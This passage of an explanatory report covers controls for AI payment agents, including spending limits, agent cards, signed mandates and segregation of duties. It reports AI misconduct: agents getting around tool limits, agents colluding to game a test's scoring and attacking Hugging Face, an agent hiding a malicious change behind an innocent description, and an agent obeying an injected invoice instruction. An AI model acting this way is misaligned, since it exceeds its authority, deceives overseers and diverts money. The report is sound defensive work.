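Least privilege matters more for agents than for bots. The Federal RPA Community of Practice considers bots less risky than people from a strict compliance standpoint, because bots can do only what someone programmed them to do. If an invoice bot has permission to edit supplier records but its script never does so, that permission is dangerous mainly if someone steals the bot's password or changes its script. An agent might use the permission on its own, because doing so seems helpful or because an invoice contains an instruction to do so.

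### Lessons that rest on fixed behaviour

Testing worked well for bots because their behaviour was fixed. A script with six yes-or-no checks has at most 64 paths, so a tester can try each one with a sample invoice. A bot that handles an invoice correctly today will handle an identical one correctly tomorrow if nothing else has changed. Auditors rely on this when they test an automated control once instead of sampling it many times. Eulerich and colleagues still recommend regular tests, because the systems around a bot change.

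An agent reads free text, so nobody can list every path it might take. If it processes 1,000 test invoices without diverting any money, the company can be 95% confident that the true diversion rate is below about 0.3%. For a company whose agents make 1,000 payments of $5,000 a month, a rate of 0.3% would still mean about three diverted payments, or $15,000, each month. The estimate also assumes that live invoices resemble the test ones and that the agent doesn't recognise the test.

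Approving a prompt also gives a company less assurance than approving a bot's script, because the script determines what the bot will do, while the prompt is only a request to the agent. The company should still control changes to prompts, but it can't treat an approved prompt as proof of how the agent will behave.

Agents also change the exception queue. A bot sends every bill that fails a comparison to the queue. Companies want agents partly because they can resolve exceptions, so an agent may decide which bills a person sees. A short queue could then mean that the agent is resolving exceptions correctly, or that it is passing bills it should have stopped. To tell the difference, the company would have to check some of the bills that never reached the queue. The staff who do this must still know the work, and the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* lists the loss of that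 knowledge among the main risks of bots.

### An invoice with changed bank details

Suppose the chair supplier's next $4,800 bill has a new bank account number and a note asking the company to update its records before paying. The supplier may have changed banks, or a criminal may have sent the bill.

The invoice bot doesn't read bank details, so it enters the bill as usual and the payment goes to the old account on file. If the note is a fraud, it fails, though only by accident. If the note is genuine, the payment goes to an account that the supplier may have closed. A better script would compare the new account number with the one on file and send every mismatch to the exception queue, however persuasive the note was, and a clerk would call the supplier on a known phone number. A badly designed script that copied new account numbers into the supplier records would be just as consistent,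 but it would redirect payments whenever a fraudulent note arrived.

An agent could do better than either script. It might notice that the sender's email address differs by one letter from the supplier's usual one, hold the bill and explain the problem to a clerk. But it might instead accept the note as an instruction. If it can edit supplier records, it could change the account number and then pass the bill. If it can't, it might ask another agent to make the change, or use a virtual card to pay through a link in the note. A misaligned agent could write the change request itself, without a criminal's involvement.

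The safest arrangement is probably to keep the bot's comparison and put it outside the agent's control. A fixed script would check the account number on every bank transfer against the supplier records, and only an employee who had called the supplier could change those records. The agent could still read the note and draft the query. The call would slow down genuine changes of bank details, but suppliers rarely change banks. The script would protect only bank transfers, so the company would need a separate rule for card payments.

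## Spending limits, agent cards and payment permissions

A spending limit caps losses even if nobody recognises a bad payment, as long as the agent can't raise the limit or pay by another route.

### Kinds of limit

The examples in this table are for an agent that buys office furniture.

| Limit | Example | Who can enforce it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per payment | $5,000 | The company's payment system, a bank, a card issuer or a digital wallet | Many smaller payments |
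| Per period | $25,000 a month | Any of these, if it records every payment the agent makes | Spending the whole amount on the first day |
| Payee | Three approved suppliers | The payment system by bank account, a card issuer by merchant, a wallet by address | Unneeded purchases from those suppliers |
| Category | Furniture shops only | A card issuer, using the code that classifies each merchant | Any furniture shop, including a fake one |
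| Single use | One card number for one order | A card issuer, or a payment system that issues one-time permissions | A bad first payment |
| Expiry | The card stops working on Friday | Whoever issued the card or permission | Anything before Friday |

A company can also restrict the currency, the payment method and whether an agent may pass its authority to another agent. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company ChainIT, defines an agent's authority as the intersection of all its constraints. A payment has to satisfy every limit, so the agent can't pay an unapproved supplier even if the price is low.

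*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, points out that loose spending limits permit large unauthorised payments, while tight ones block legitimate work.

### Where the limit sits

A spending limit in the agent's prompt, such as "never spend more than $5,000", is the easiest kind to set but also the weakest. The agent may misread a total or accept a false claim in an invoice that the limit has changed, and a misaligned agent may ignore the instruction. Monthly limits are even harder to enforce this way, because an agent can lose track of earlier payments during a long task and may have no record of what other agents have spent.

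Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which the company's model, Claude, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. In another case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. The cases Anthropic had identified had minimal real-world impact. Because they are individual examples, they don't show how often a purchasing agent would do something similar.

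The web-page case is especially relevant to payments because the limits were in the tool and Claude found another route. Moving a spending limit out of the prompt and into software may therefore not be enough. If the example company's purchasing program blocks orders above $5,000, but the agent also has an ordinary company card number, the agent can place the order on the supplier's website. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded to its findings by cutting live web access for internal evaluations. The equivalent for a payments agent is to remove every way of paying except the one the limit covers.

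A company can keep its bank passwords and card numbers in its own payment system, separate from the agent. The agent sends payment requests to that system, which applies fixed rules to decide whether to pay. The system can also check each request against orders, budgets and other agents' spending. But anyone with administrator access can change the rules, including an agent that obtains that access.

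A bank or card issuer can enforce a spending limit outside the company, where an agent with access only to the company's systems can't edit it. But the issuer usually receives the merchant's name and the total, but not a list of what the agent bought. It therefore makes sense to set detailed rules in the company's system and a hard cap at the bank or issuer.

Companies that pay in digital currency can put the limit in the wallet that holds it. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes three designs. In one, the agent can spend only through a program on the blockchain that restricts what the agent can do. In another, the owner approves a fixed allowance of a currency, and the blockchain rejects transfers above it. The most flexible design is a programmable wallet that checks each payment against rules, such as limits on total spending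 or frequency. These limits are strong if the agent doesn't control the wallet's settings, but a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

### Agent cards

According to PYMNTS, Mercury's Agent Cards let a person create a virtual card for an agent and set the card's budget, eligible merchants and spending categories. The agent can then buy things without anyone approving each purchase. Mercury declines transactions outside the rules, and the agent can't raise its own limit. Mercury's chief executive said customers had already been giving agents ordinary virtual cards, so the new product partly adds controls to an existing practice.

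For the office chairs, an employee could create a card that works once, at one furniture shop, for up to $4,800. The agent enters the card number at the shop's checkout, and the shop sends a request through the card network to the issuer. The issuer compares the merchant and amount with the card's rules before approving the payment. A criminal who steals the number after the purchase can't use it, because the card works only once.

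Corpay, another payments company, lets approved agents create the virtual cards themselves. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments* that each card can be for a specific transaction or purpose and include limits and restrictions. This is convenient for a company that places hundreds of small orders. But a limit on each card isn't enough if an agent can create more cards. Ten cards with $5,000 limits would let an agent spend $50,000, so the company also needs a cap on the total across all the agent's cards.

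Many suppliers accept only bank transfers, which agent cards don't cover. A company that gives its agents cards and also lets them propose transfers should count both against the same monthly limit. Otherwise an agent with a $25,000 limit on each could spend $50,000.

### Signed payment mandates

Unlike a card's rules, signed payment mandates record what someone asked the agent to buy. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a mandate is a digitally signed statement of what the user authorised. Blackburn and colleagues explain that AP2 ties mandates to the contents of a transaction with a hash, a short code that software calculates from the transaction's details. Changing any of those details produces a different hash.

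Suppose an office manager signs a mandate for 40 chairs from a named shop at $4,800. If the agent then tries to buy 400 chairs or use a different shop, the hash of the new order won't match the one in the mandate. A shop or payment company that checks the mandate can refuse the order. In a later dispute, the signed mandate is much better evidence of what the manager wanted than the agent's own account.

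Mao and colleagues add that recording the stated intention separately from the payment lets software catch discrepancies between the two before the money leaves. For example, an agent may choose the right purchase but enter the wrong units or currency in the payment instruction.

A mandate protects the company better when it is more specific. One that authorises "office supplies up to $5,000" would let the agent choose both the supplier and the goods. The signature is also worthless as a control if the agent can use the manager's signing key. An agent might also present a valid mandate twice, which researchers have tried to prevent by adding a single-use rule to AP2. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues found that AP2 still had no widely adopted reference implementation, so most companies probably couldn't rely on shops to check its mandates.

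### A $3,800 payment and a $50,000 proposal

Blackburn and colleagues work through a case with the same limits as the example company. Jane, a finance director, may approve supplier payments of up to $100,000 but needs a second approver for anything above $25,000. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-computing suppliers up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month, and does not allow it to delegate that authority.

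The agent proposes to pay a routine invoice for $3,800.

1. The agent writes out the payment's exact details, including the recipient's account, and the system calculates a hash of them.
2. Fixed rules check the supplier, the amount and whether the agent's authority is still current.
3. The system reserves $3,800 of the month's allowance so that no other payment can use it.
4. The system issues a credential that permits this payment once and expires within seconds or minutes.
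5. The software that connects to the bank recalculates the hash from the instruction it is about to send, and pays only if the two hashes match.

Later in the month, $5,000 of the allowance remains and the agent submits two $4,000 requests at the same moment. If the system only checked the balance, it could approve both requests against the same $5,000, and the agent would spend $8,000. Instead, the system reserves money for one request at a time, so the first reservation leaves $1,000 and the second fails.

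The agent then prepares a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, which it may propose but can't make. Jane and the second approver must both approve the same hash. The system then checks the rules again and can issue a single-use credential. The approval covers only that payment, and the agent's limits stay at $5,000 and $25,000.

This design would stop someone from changing the supplier's bank account after Jane approved the payment, because the hash would change too. It wouldn't help if the invoice Jane approved already contained a criminal's account number. Blackburn and colleagues accept that deceived approvers, collusion and wrong source data remain risks. ChainIT is describing its own product, and the case illustrates how the controls should fit together but provides no evidence of how well they work in practice.

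### The most that agents can divert before detection

A limit for each period also sets a ceiling on what a company can lose before it discovers a problem:

**maximum loss = number of agents × allowance per period × number of periods touched**

A delay counts as touching a period if it includes any part of that period, because an agent can spend a month's allowance in one day. Suppose the example company's agents start diverting money on January 31 and the company finds out 45 days later, in mid-March. The agents can spend January's allowance on January 31, February's on February 1 and March's on March 1. The ceiling is therefore 200 × $25,000 × 3 = $15 million, or 30% of the year's pre-tax profit. Multiplying $5 million a month by a month and a half would give $7.5 million, half the ceiling.

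More generally, if each period lasts *p* days, a delay covering *D* days overlaps at most 1 + (*D* − 1)/*p* periods, with the fraction rounded up. Shorter periods reduce the ceiling, and so does a rolling limit, which counts spending over the previous 30 days instead of starting again on the first of the month. An agent that has spent its full allowance then has to wait 30 days to spend more. The table gives the ceiling for all 200 agents.

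| Time to detection | $25,000 per calendar month | $25,000 per rolling 30 days | $6,000 per calendar week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 days | $10 million | $5 million | $2.4 million |
| 10 days | $10 million | $5 million | $3.6 million |
| 45 days | $15 million | $10 million | $9.6 million |

A weekly limit of $6,000 allows slightly more spending in a year than $25,000 a month, and still covers the $4,800 chairs. Its ceiling on losses is much lower when the company detects diversion quickly. With a monthly limit, cutting the delay from ten days to two doesn't change the ceiling, so faster checks help more if the company also shortens the limit's period.

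These ceilings are far above the likely loss. If every agent diverted its whole allowance, none could buy what the company needed, and employees would soon complain that their orders hadn't arrived. The diversion would be harder to notice if each agent took only money that it didn't need for its work. If the average agent needs $10,000 a month, the other $15,000 of its allowance is spare. That adds up to $3 million a month across the company, or $9 million over the three months.

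A cap on the agents' combined spending would remove most of that spare money. If the example company set one at $2.5 million a month, any single agent could still spend $25,000 in a busy month, but the three-month ceiling would fall from $15 million to $7.5 million, and the spare amount from $9 million to $1.5 million. The disadvantage is that a few faulty agents could use up the allowance for all the others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a similar problem in which a team of agents exhausts a shared daily pool of credits and all their tasks stall. Keeping the individual limits as well should make this less likely.

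### Split payments and wrong purposes

An agent can get around a per-payment limit by splitting a payment, and a monthly limit may only slow it down. It could send a supplier $48,000 by paying five $4,800 invoices this month and five more next month, or ten agents could each pay one invoice on the same day. Zhang and colleagues warn that individually valid payments can together exceed the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing, and that agents working together can spread the payments among themselves.

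The company could respond by limiting the total its agents pay to one supplier, for example by requiring a person to approve payments once the agents' combined spending with that supplier passes $10,000 in 30 days. This would catch the third of the ten invoices. It would also hold up some legitimate repeat orders, and it wouldn't catch an agent that divided the money among several fake suppliers. The payee limit has to prevent that, so an agent shouldn't be able to add suppliers to the approved list.

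Approved payees are not always safe. An online marketplace may count as one merchant but have thousands of sellers, one of whom could be a criminal. An approved cloud-computing supplier is more worrying, because a misaligned agent could buy computing capacity there for its own use. The payment would meet the limits on payee, category and budget, so someone would have to check what the capacity was used for to detect the misuse.

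An agent can also exceed its authority while trying to save money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent buys from a cheaper seller instead, the purchase stays within the card's limit but falls outside the approval. The company may have chosen the named supplier for reasons the agent didn't know about, such as a security review.

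An agent's permission is often broader than the decision behind it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system turns this into a general permission to send email, so the mail service correctly accepts a message to someone else. Under the paper's test, the controls must allow only what the approved policy allows. A card with a $5,000 limit at any furniture shop fails that test if the manager approved only 40 chairs from one supplier. A single-use card for that supplier comes much closer to passing, although the agent could still order the wrong chairs.

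### Extra agents and repeated requests

The loss ceiling holds only if the number of agents is fixed. If each of the example company's 200 agents could create another agent with its own $25,000 allowance, the 45-day ceiling would double to $30 million. This can happen without dishonesty, because agents often divide a large task among helpers. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent allowed to buy one item delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the company ends up with two items.

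The remedy is to make helper agents share their parent's budget. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for multi-agent systems, requires that the budgets of all the helpers a parent creates add up to no more than the parent has left. If an agent has $10,000 left and gives one helper $6,000, it can give a second at most $4,000. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a similar rule in which budgets can only shrink as agents delegate. In that design, the surrounding infrastructure keeps the count and the agents can't negotiate it, which matters because an agent that kept its own count could misreport it.

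Repeated requests cause a related problem. Suppose an agent orders the chairs, the connection times out, and the agent orders them again. If the first order went through, the company has bought 80 chairs. Payment systems usually prevent this by giving each purchase an identifier and ignoring a second request with the same one. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may not repeat the request exactly. It might split the order in two or switch to another tool, and the system would then treat the retry as a new purchase. The company should keep that $4,800 reserved until it knows what happened to the first order.

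### Authority that changes during a task

A limit can also fail because the agent is using an old one. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Several days into the negotiation, the employee in charge realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Since the seller is another organisation, the buyer's only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

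Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent should seek confirmation before it commits to the deal, and that the marketplace could add a cooling-off period during which the buyer can intervene. Confirmation would be a stronger safeguard if the marketplace requested it, because it wouldn't depend on the agent remembering to ask. A card limit might not have prevented the loss, because the company might already have owed the seller $20,000 by the time the issuer declined the payment. Limits therefore have to cover orders and contracts as well as payments.

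Expiry dates solve only part of this problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a permission can outlast its task, and that an action valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. Constantly asking a person to reauthorise the agent would be safer in theory, but people who get too many requests tend to grant broad standing approvals. Automatically checking the current limit at every order and payment avoids that problem and takes little computing power.

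Cancelling an agent's authority doesn't cancel requests it has already sent. Zhou and Zhang explain that cancelling those requires the cooperation of the service carrying them out. A company that discovers diversion should therefore contact its bank about pending payments at the same time as it cancels the agent's credentials.

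## Segregation of duties when agents share a model

A spending limit caps the loss from a bad payment but doesn't detect it. Companies rely largely on segregation of duties to detect bad payments. They divide each transaction among several parties so that no single party can request, approve, pay and record it, and any party that sees the payment can object. This works less well when the parties are AI agents running on the same model.

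### Why divided duties work on people

A payables clerk who wants to steal $4,800 can enter a false invoice for chairs, but a manager has to approve it. The clerk must either deceive the manager or recruit them. Recruiting is risky because a manager who refuses can report the clerk. If the theft needs two accomplices, and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, there is a 51% chance that at least one does. Accomplices who agree must also keep the secret for as long as anyone might investigate.

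*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), an analysis of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, fits this account. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The median loss was $55,000 when one person committed the fraud and $324,000 when three or more did. Part of the difference is probably because people who collude can get past controls that would stop each of them alone, although large thefts may also need more people. The study covers only discovered frauds, so it may miss the groups that hid their collusion best.

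### The duties matrix

Companies use a duties matrix to decide which duties to separate. Each cell in this matrix describes the risk of one party holding both duties.

| | Edit supplier records | Approve invoices | Release payments | Reconcile the bank account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Approve invoices** | Invents a supplier and approves its bills | | | |
| **Release payments** | Redirects a genuine payment | Pays a bill nobody else has checked | | |
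| **Reconcile the bank account** | Explains away payments to a false supplier | Explains away a bill that was wrong | Hides a theft | |
| **Change an agent's rules** | Turns off the check on new bank details | Raises the match tolerance | Raises the payment limit | Loosens the definition of a match |

Software compares each user's permissions with the matrix and flags any conflicting pair. If a manager who approves invoices gains permission to edit supplier records, the company removes one of the two permissions. A company with too few staff to separate these duties can have someone else review the manager's work.

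The last row matters mostly for agents. *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (Chaudhry and Saxena, 2026), another Uniqus Consultech paper, warns that one AI system may both set the processing rules and carry out transactions under them. It also describes agents that are allowed to fix exceptions and might change an amount or an account code so that a bill passes an automated check. A matrix written for people could easily treat such corrections as harmless clerical work.

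### One agent, or one chain of agents, across several systems

Companies often apply the matrix to each system separately, so they can miss an agent whose conflicting permissions are in different systems, especially if it has a different account name in each.

The problem can arise even if no agent has conflicting permissions. Acciarri and Sullivan describe an unnamed technology company with agents in four systems. One closed sales, another recorded the revenue, a third bought the outside services needed to fulfil the contracts, and a fourth updated sales commissions. Every agent passed its access review. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the profit on the deal. This happened because nobody had reviewed the economics of the whole chain. The example involves waste, not theft, and it doesn't show how often this happens, but a dishonest agent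 could exploit the same gap.

Acciarri and Sullivan recommend checking duties across the whole transaction chain. For the office chairs, that could work as follows:

1. The company gives the purchase one identifier, which every system uses from the request to the bank statement.
2. Each system logs the identifier, the agent that acted and the permission it used.
3. Software collects the logs and lists who performed each duty.
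4. The software flags the purchase if one party performed two conflicting duties, even in different systems.

The company also has to decide who counts as a party. KPMG describes an orchestrator, an agent that assigns invoice matching, research into discrepancies and contact with suppliers to specialised agents, then sends the result for approval. The logs would show several agents, but the orchestrator may have decided what each one saw. KPMG warns that such a workflow can merge separate roles into a single process. Counting the orchestrator as a party to every step it directs would be safer. Approval should happen outside the orchestrator's control, and if it didn't, the software would then flag almost every purchase.

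### Several agents on one model

Suppose the example company solves these problems. Separate agents prepare, approve and release payments, each with its own credentials, and no orchestrator directs all three. The matrix shows no conflicts, but all the agents still run on the same model.

KPMG argues that people on a team naturally check one another because they have different perspectives, whereas a single flaw in a shared model can affect every agent at once. An invoice layout that confuses the preparing agent will probably confuse the approving agent too, and a planted instruction will probably mislead both agents if both read it. KPMG adds that an agent may accept another agent's wrong output because checking it isn't part of its task.

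A shared model also removes a risk that deters people from colluding, that of being reported by the colleague they approach. If training has inclined the model to pass disputed bills to clear the queue, the approving agent has that inclination too, so the bill goes through without either agent proposing it to the other.

### How often two checkers miss the same payment

The value of a second checker depends on how often it catches what the first one missed. Suppose each checker misses a fraction *p* of bad payments. Give each checker a score of 1 when it misses a payment and 0 when it catches it. Each score then has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation between the scores, *ρ*, is their covariance divided by that variance:

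*ρ* = (P(both miss) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Rearranging this gives the joint miss rate:

**P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)**

If two checkers each miss 5% of bad payments and their misses are independent (*ρ* = 0), 0.25% of bad payments get past both. With a correlation of 0.6, that share rises to 0.25% + 0.6 × 4.75%, or 3.1%.

Suppose criminals send the example company 1,000 false invoices for $5,000 each. One checker that misses 5% of false invoices would pass 50 of them, worth $250,000. If a second checker had the same miss rate and its errors were independent of the first's, both would pass only two or three invoices, worth about $12,500. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, both would pass 31, worth $155,000, because the second checker would miss 62% of the invoices that the first one missed.

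The joint miss rate is an average, so even a low rate offers little protection against an attacker who keeps sending an invoice that has already got past both checkers.

### Whether another vendor's model makes different mistakes

An obvious remedy is to buy the approving agent's model from a different vendor. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how much this might help by giving the same two sets of questions to 15 models from nine vendor families. One set mixed mathematics, science and general knowledge, and the other contained harder exam questions. This table shows the formula's results for the measured correlations, again assuming that each checker misses 5% of bad payments.

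| Pair of checkers | Correlation | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent checkers | 0 | 0.25% |
| Different vendors, harder questions | 0.380 | 2.1% |
| Same vendor, harder questions | 0.402 | 2.2% |
| Different vendors, mixed questions | 0.459 | 2.4% |
| Same vendor, mixed questions | 0.528 | 2.8% |
| Checkers that always miss the same payments | 1 | 5% |

Switching vendors closes only about 13% of the gap between the same-vendor pair and independent checkers on the mixed questions, and about 5% on the harder ones. However, the same-vendor pairs were different models. Two copies of one model would probably share even more mistakes, so a company that uses one model throughout may gain more from switching than these figures suggest.

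Companies can also compare two models' outputs and investigate any difference. This catches an error even when both models are wrong, provided they are wrong in different ways. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, so better models may not solve the problem.

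Adding more checkers doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judgments about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A panel of *k* judges with average correlation *ρ* is equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes, or about 2.2 here. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and their unanimous answers were wrong about 9% of the time. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, so people share mistakes too, but fewer.

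A company that stops a payment whenever any checker objects could catch more bad payments than one that uses a majority vote, but it would also stop many more good ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

Some evidence supports using another vendor's model as the checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a checker from a different model family often helps more than a model checking its own work, and that the advantage grows as models get stronger. This is compatible with Chen's results, because a checker can be better than a copy of the first model and still be far from independent. Another vendor's model is worth using, but a company shouldn't multiply the two miss rates as if the models' errors were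 independent.

None of these studies used invoices, so a company should measure how correlated the models' errors are on its own payments. It could plant 1,000 faulty invoices among real ones and count how many get past each model and how many get past both. If each model misses 50 and their errors are independent, two or three invoices should get past both, so 30 would be a clear sign that the errors are correlated. This test covers only mistakes, not hidden aims that the models might share. Models from different vendors may be less likely to share such an aim, but similar training could give them similar bad habits, and the studies of errors don't settle which effect matters more.

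### The July 2026 OpenAI incident

Agents can make the same mistake without any contact, but most joint schemes need communication, so a company might hope to prevent such schemes by isolating its agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a case in which isolation failed. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, worked with a staff member from another group, Redwood Research.

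OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could fool it.

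These agents showed little of the reluctance to collude that protects divided duties among people. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours, over 90% quickly joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the others, whereas a human accomplice would usually want a share of the proceeds. The agents also divided up the work. In a random sample of 30, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

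This shows that separate tasks and separate computing environments don't guarantee that agents will act separately, but it is much weaker evidence of how often finance agents would collude over money. The agents were asked to hack software in a test, no payments were involved, and only a small minority joined the message board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Both models came from OpenAI, so the case doesn't show whether agents from rival vendors would cooperate as readily. The investigation didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

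A payables department could still create similar conditions. If a company scores all its agents on how many invoices they clear, and some invoices can't legitimately clear, the agents all have a reason to help one another bypass the checks. They also need to share records to do their work, so the company can't isolate them completely.

The investigation itself faced the problem of related models reviewing one another. METR relied heavily on AI agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts. Commenters on LessWrong pointed to a footnote in the report about an agent that had submitted a malicious software change with an innocent description. The AI reviewer's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. METR found no specific evidence that either reviewer was deliberately covering for the agent,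 but an auditor who read only their summaries would have been misled.

### Remedies and their costs

The most useful second check is often one that fails for different reasons from the first, even if it is less accurate. If two models each missed 5% of bad payments, 2.4% would get past both, based on Chen's figure for different vendors on mixed questions. If the second check were instead a fixed rule that missed 20%, but independently of the model, only 1% would get past both. A rule that compares bank account numbers with the supplier records is fairly close to independent, because a persuasive invoice has no effect on it.

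*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes a design based on this idea. Agents can analyse and recommend, but a fixed rule authorises each transaction. Auditors receive the record of the rule's decision, not the model's explanation. The disadvantage is that rules block legitimate work. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found that a rule-based check refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks, although these were computer operations and not payments. At that rate, a company making 1,000 legitimate payments a month would have to sort out 111 by hand.

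A second model is easier to add to an existing process. Chaudhry and Saxena report that COSO's guidance includes "multi-model validation", in which a company compares outputs from independent models or checks them against a fixed algorithm. The company has to pay and test a second vendor, and probably send it confidential supplier data. If each model wrongly stops 3% of good invoices, the two together could stop up to 6%. KPMG also advises asking whether the orchestrator can choose which model handles a task. If it can, the company may pay for two vendors and still have one model do both jobs.

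Giving agents separate data helps even if they share a model. In a scenario from Chaudhry and Saxena, an AI tool reading a scanned fax invented a $47,000 freight charge. An approving agent that saw only the tool's output would have had no data to check the charge against, but one with the original fax or the purchase order might have noticed the error. To protect against prompt injection, the company could give the approving agent only the order, the warehouse count, the amount and the account number, and none of the supplier's free text. The agent would then question some legitimate bills that a supplier's note would have explained. The company would also need to supply this data directly, so that the first agent can't choose what the approving agent sees.

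Putting a person at one step removes the shared model from that step, but it takes time. Reviewing 1,000 payments a month at five minutes each would take 83 hours, about half of a full-time job. The company could save most of that time by having the person review only payments with new suppliers, changed bank details or unusually large bills, as long as a fixed rule selects them and not an agent. People miss bad payments too, especially if they see only the agent's summary, so the reviewer needs the original documents.

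## Human approval of payments that an agent proposes

A human approver should repeat fewer of the agent's mistakes than a second agent using the same model would. But approval is useful only if the person examines the payment, and the evidence suggests that people often don't.

### What an approver checks

Dual authorization requires two parties to approve a payment before the bank releases it. Usually one employee enters the payment and another approves it from a separate login. If an agent enters the payment, a single employee's approval can satisfy this rule even though only one person has looked at the payment. A company that relied on two people for large transfers before it used an agent should therefore still require two people besides the agent.

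For the $4,800 chair payment, the approver needs to check four things.

| Detail | What the approver asks | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payee | Is this the supplier's account, and has the number changed recently? | Supplier records |
| Amount | Does it match the agreed price and the 40 chairs delivered? | Purchase order and warehouse log |
| Purpose | Who asked for the chairs, and does the office need them? | The requisition, or the office manager |
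| Documents | Is the invoice genuine, and has the company already paid it? | Original invoice and payment history |

Software can do most of the checking of a payment's amount. The payment's purpose is harder to check, because a three-way match can confirm that someone ordered 40 chairs but not that the office needed them.

### Approving the agent's own summary

Suppose an agent proposes to send $4,800 for 40 chairs to a criminal's account and describes it as a routine payment to an existing supplier that matches the order. The agent would describe a genuine payment the same way, so approval by someone who reads only the summary doesn't protect against this fraud. The approver might catch a mistake that shows in the summary, such as $48,000 for the chairs, but not one that the summary omits because the agent hid it or failed to notice it.

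*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) measured how much the source of the description matters. In the study, 15 language models approved or refused actions that an agent proposed, some of them harmful. The models caught 30% of the harmful actions when they read the agent's description, and 98% when trusted software generated the description from the action itself. In one test, the agent proposed emailing a report to the user's boss, as requested, but secretly added an outsider as a recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when the trusted description listed both recipients. Since the approvers were models, the figures don't show how well a finance manager would do. A tired manager might also approve a payment without reading the trusted description.

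Anthropic made a similar choice with the automated reviewer for Claude Code, its programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer sees the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't see what the agent's tools returned. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool output, the reviewer got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

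### Seventy-two seconds per payment

An approver who works eight hours without breaks and approves 400 payments has 72 seconds for each one. In that time, they have to open the invoice, the order and the warehouse log, compare them, and check the bank account number. A ten-minute call to a supplier about new bank details would take as long as about eight payments. The example company would reach this volume if its 200 agents spent their full $5 million a month in payments averaging about $600.

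If a careful check takes four minutes, the same person can do 120 a day, or 30% of the total. Let *s* be the share of payments that the person reviews and *d* the share of bad payments that the person catches when reviewing them. If bad payments are as likely to get a review as good ones, the share of bad payments that pass is:

**share passing = (1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *d*) = 1 − *sd***

The first term is the share of bad payments that nobody reviews, and the second is the share that a reviewer sees but fails to catch. If a reviewer carefully checks 30% of bad payments and catches 80% of those, 76% of all bad payments get through. If the reviewer instead checks every payment for 72 seconds and catches 30% of the bad ones, 70% get through. A policy that requires a signature on every payment sets *s*, the share reviewed, to 1. The result then depends entirely on *d*, the share of reviewed bad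 payments that the approver catches, which few policies mention.

### How well people check AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that people still show this bias when they use new AI tools, although its strength depends on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

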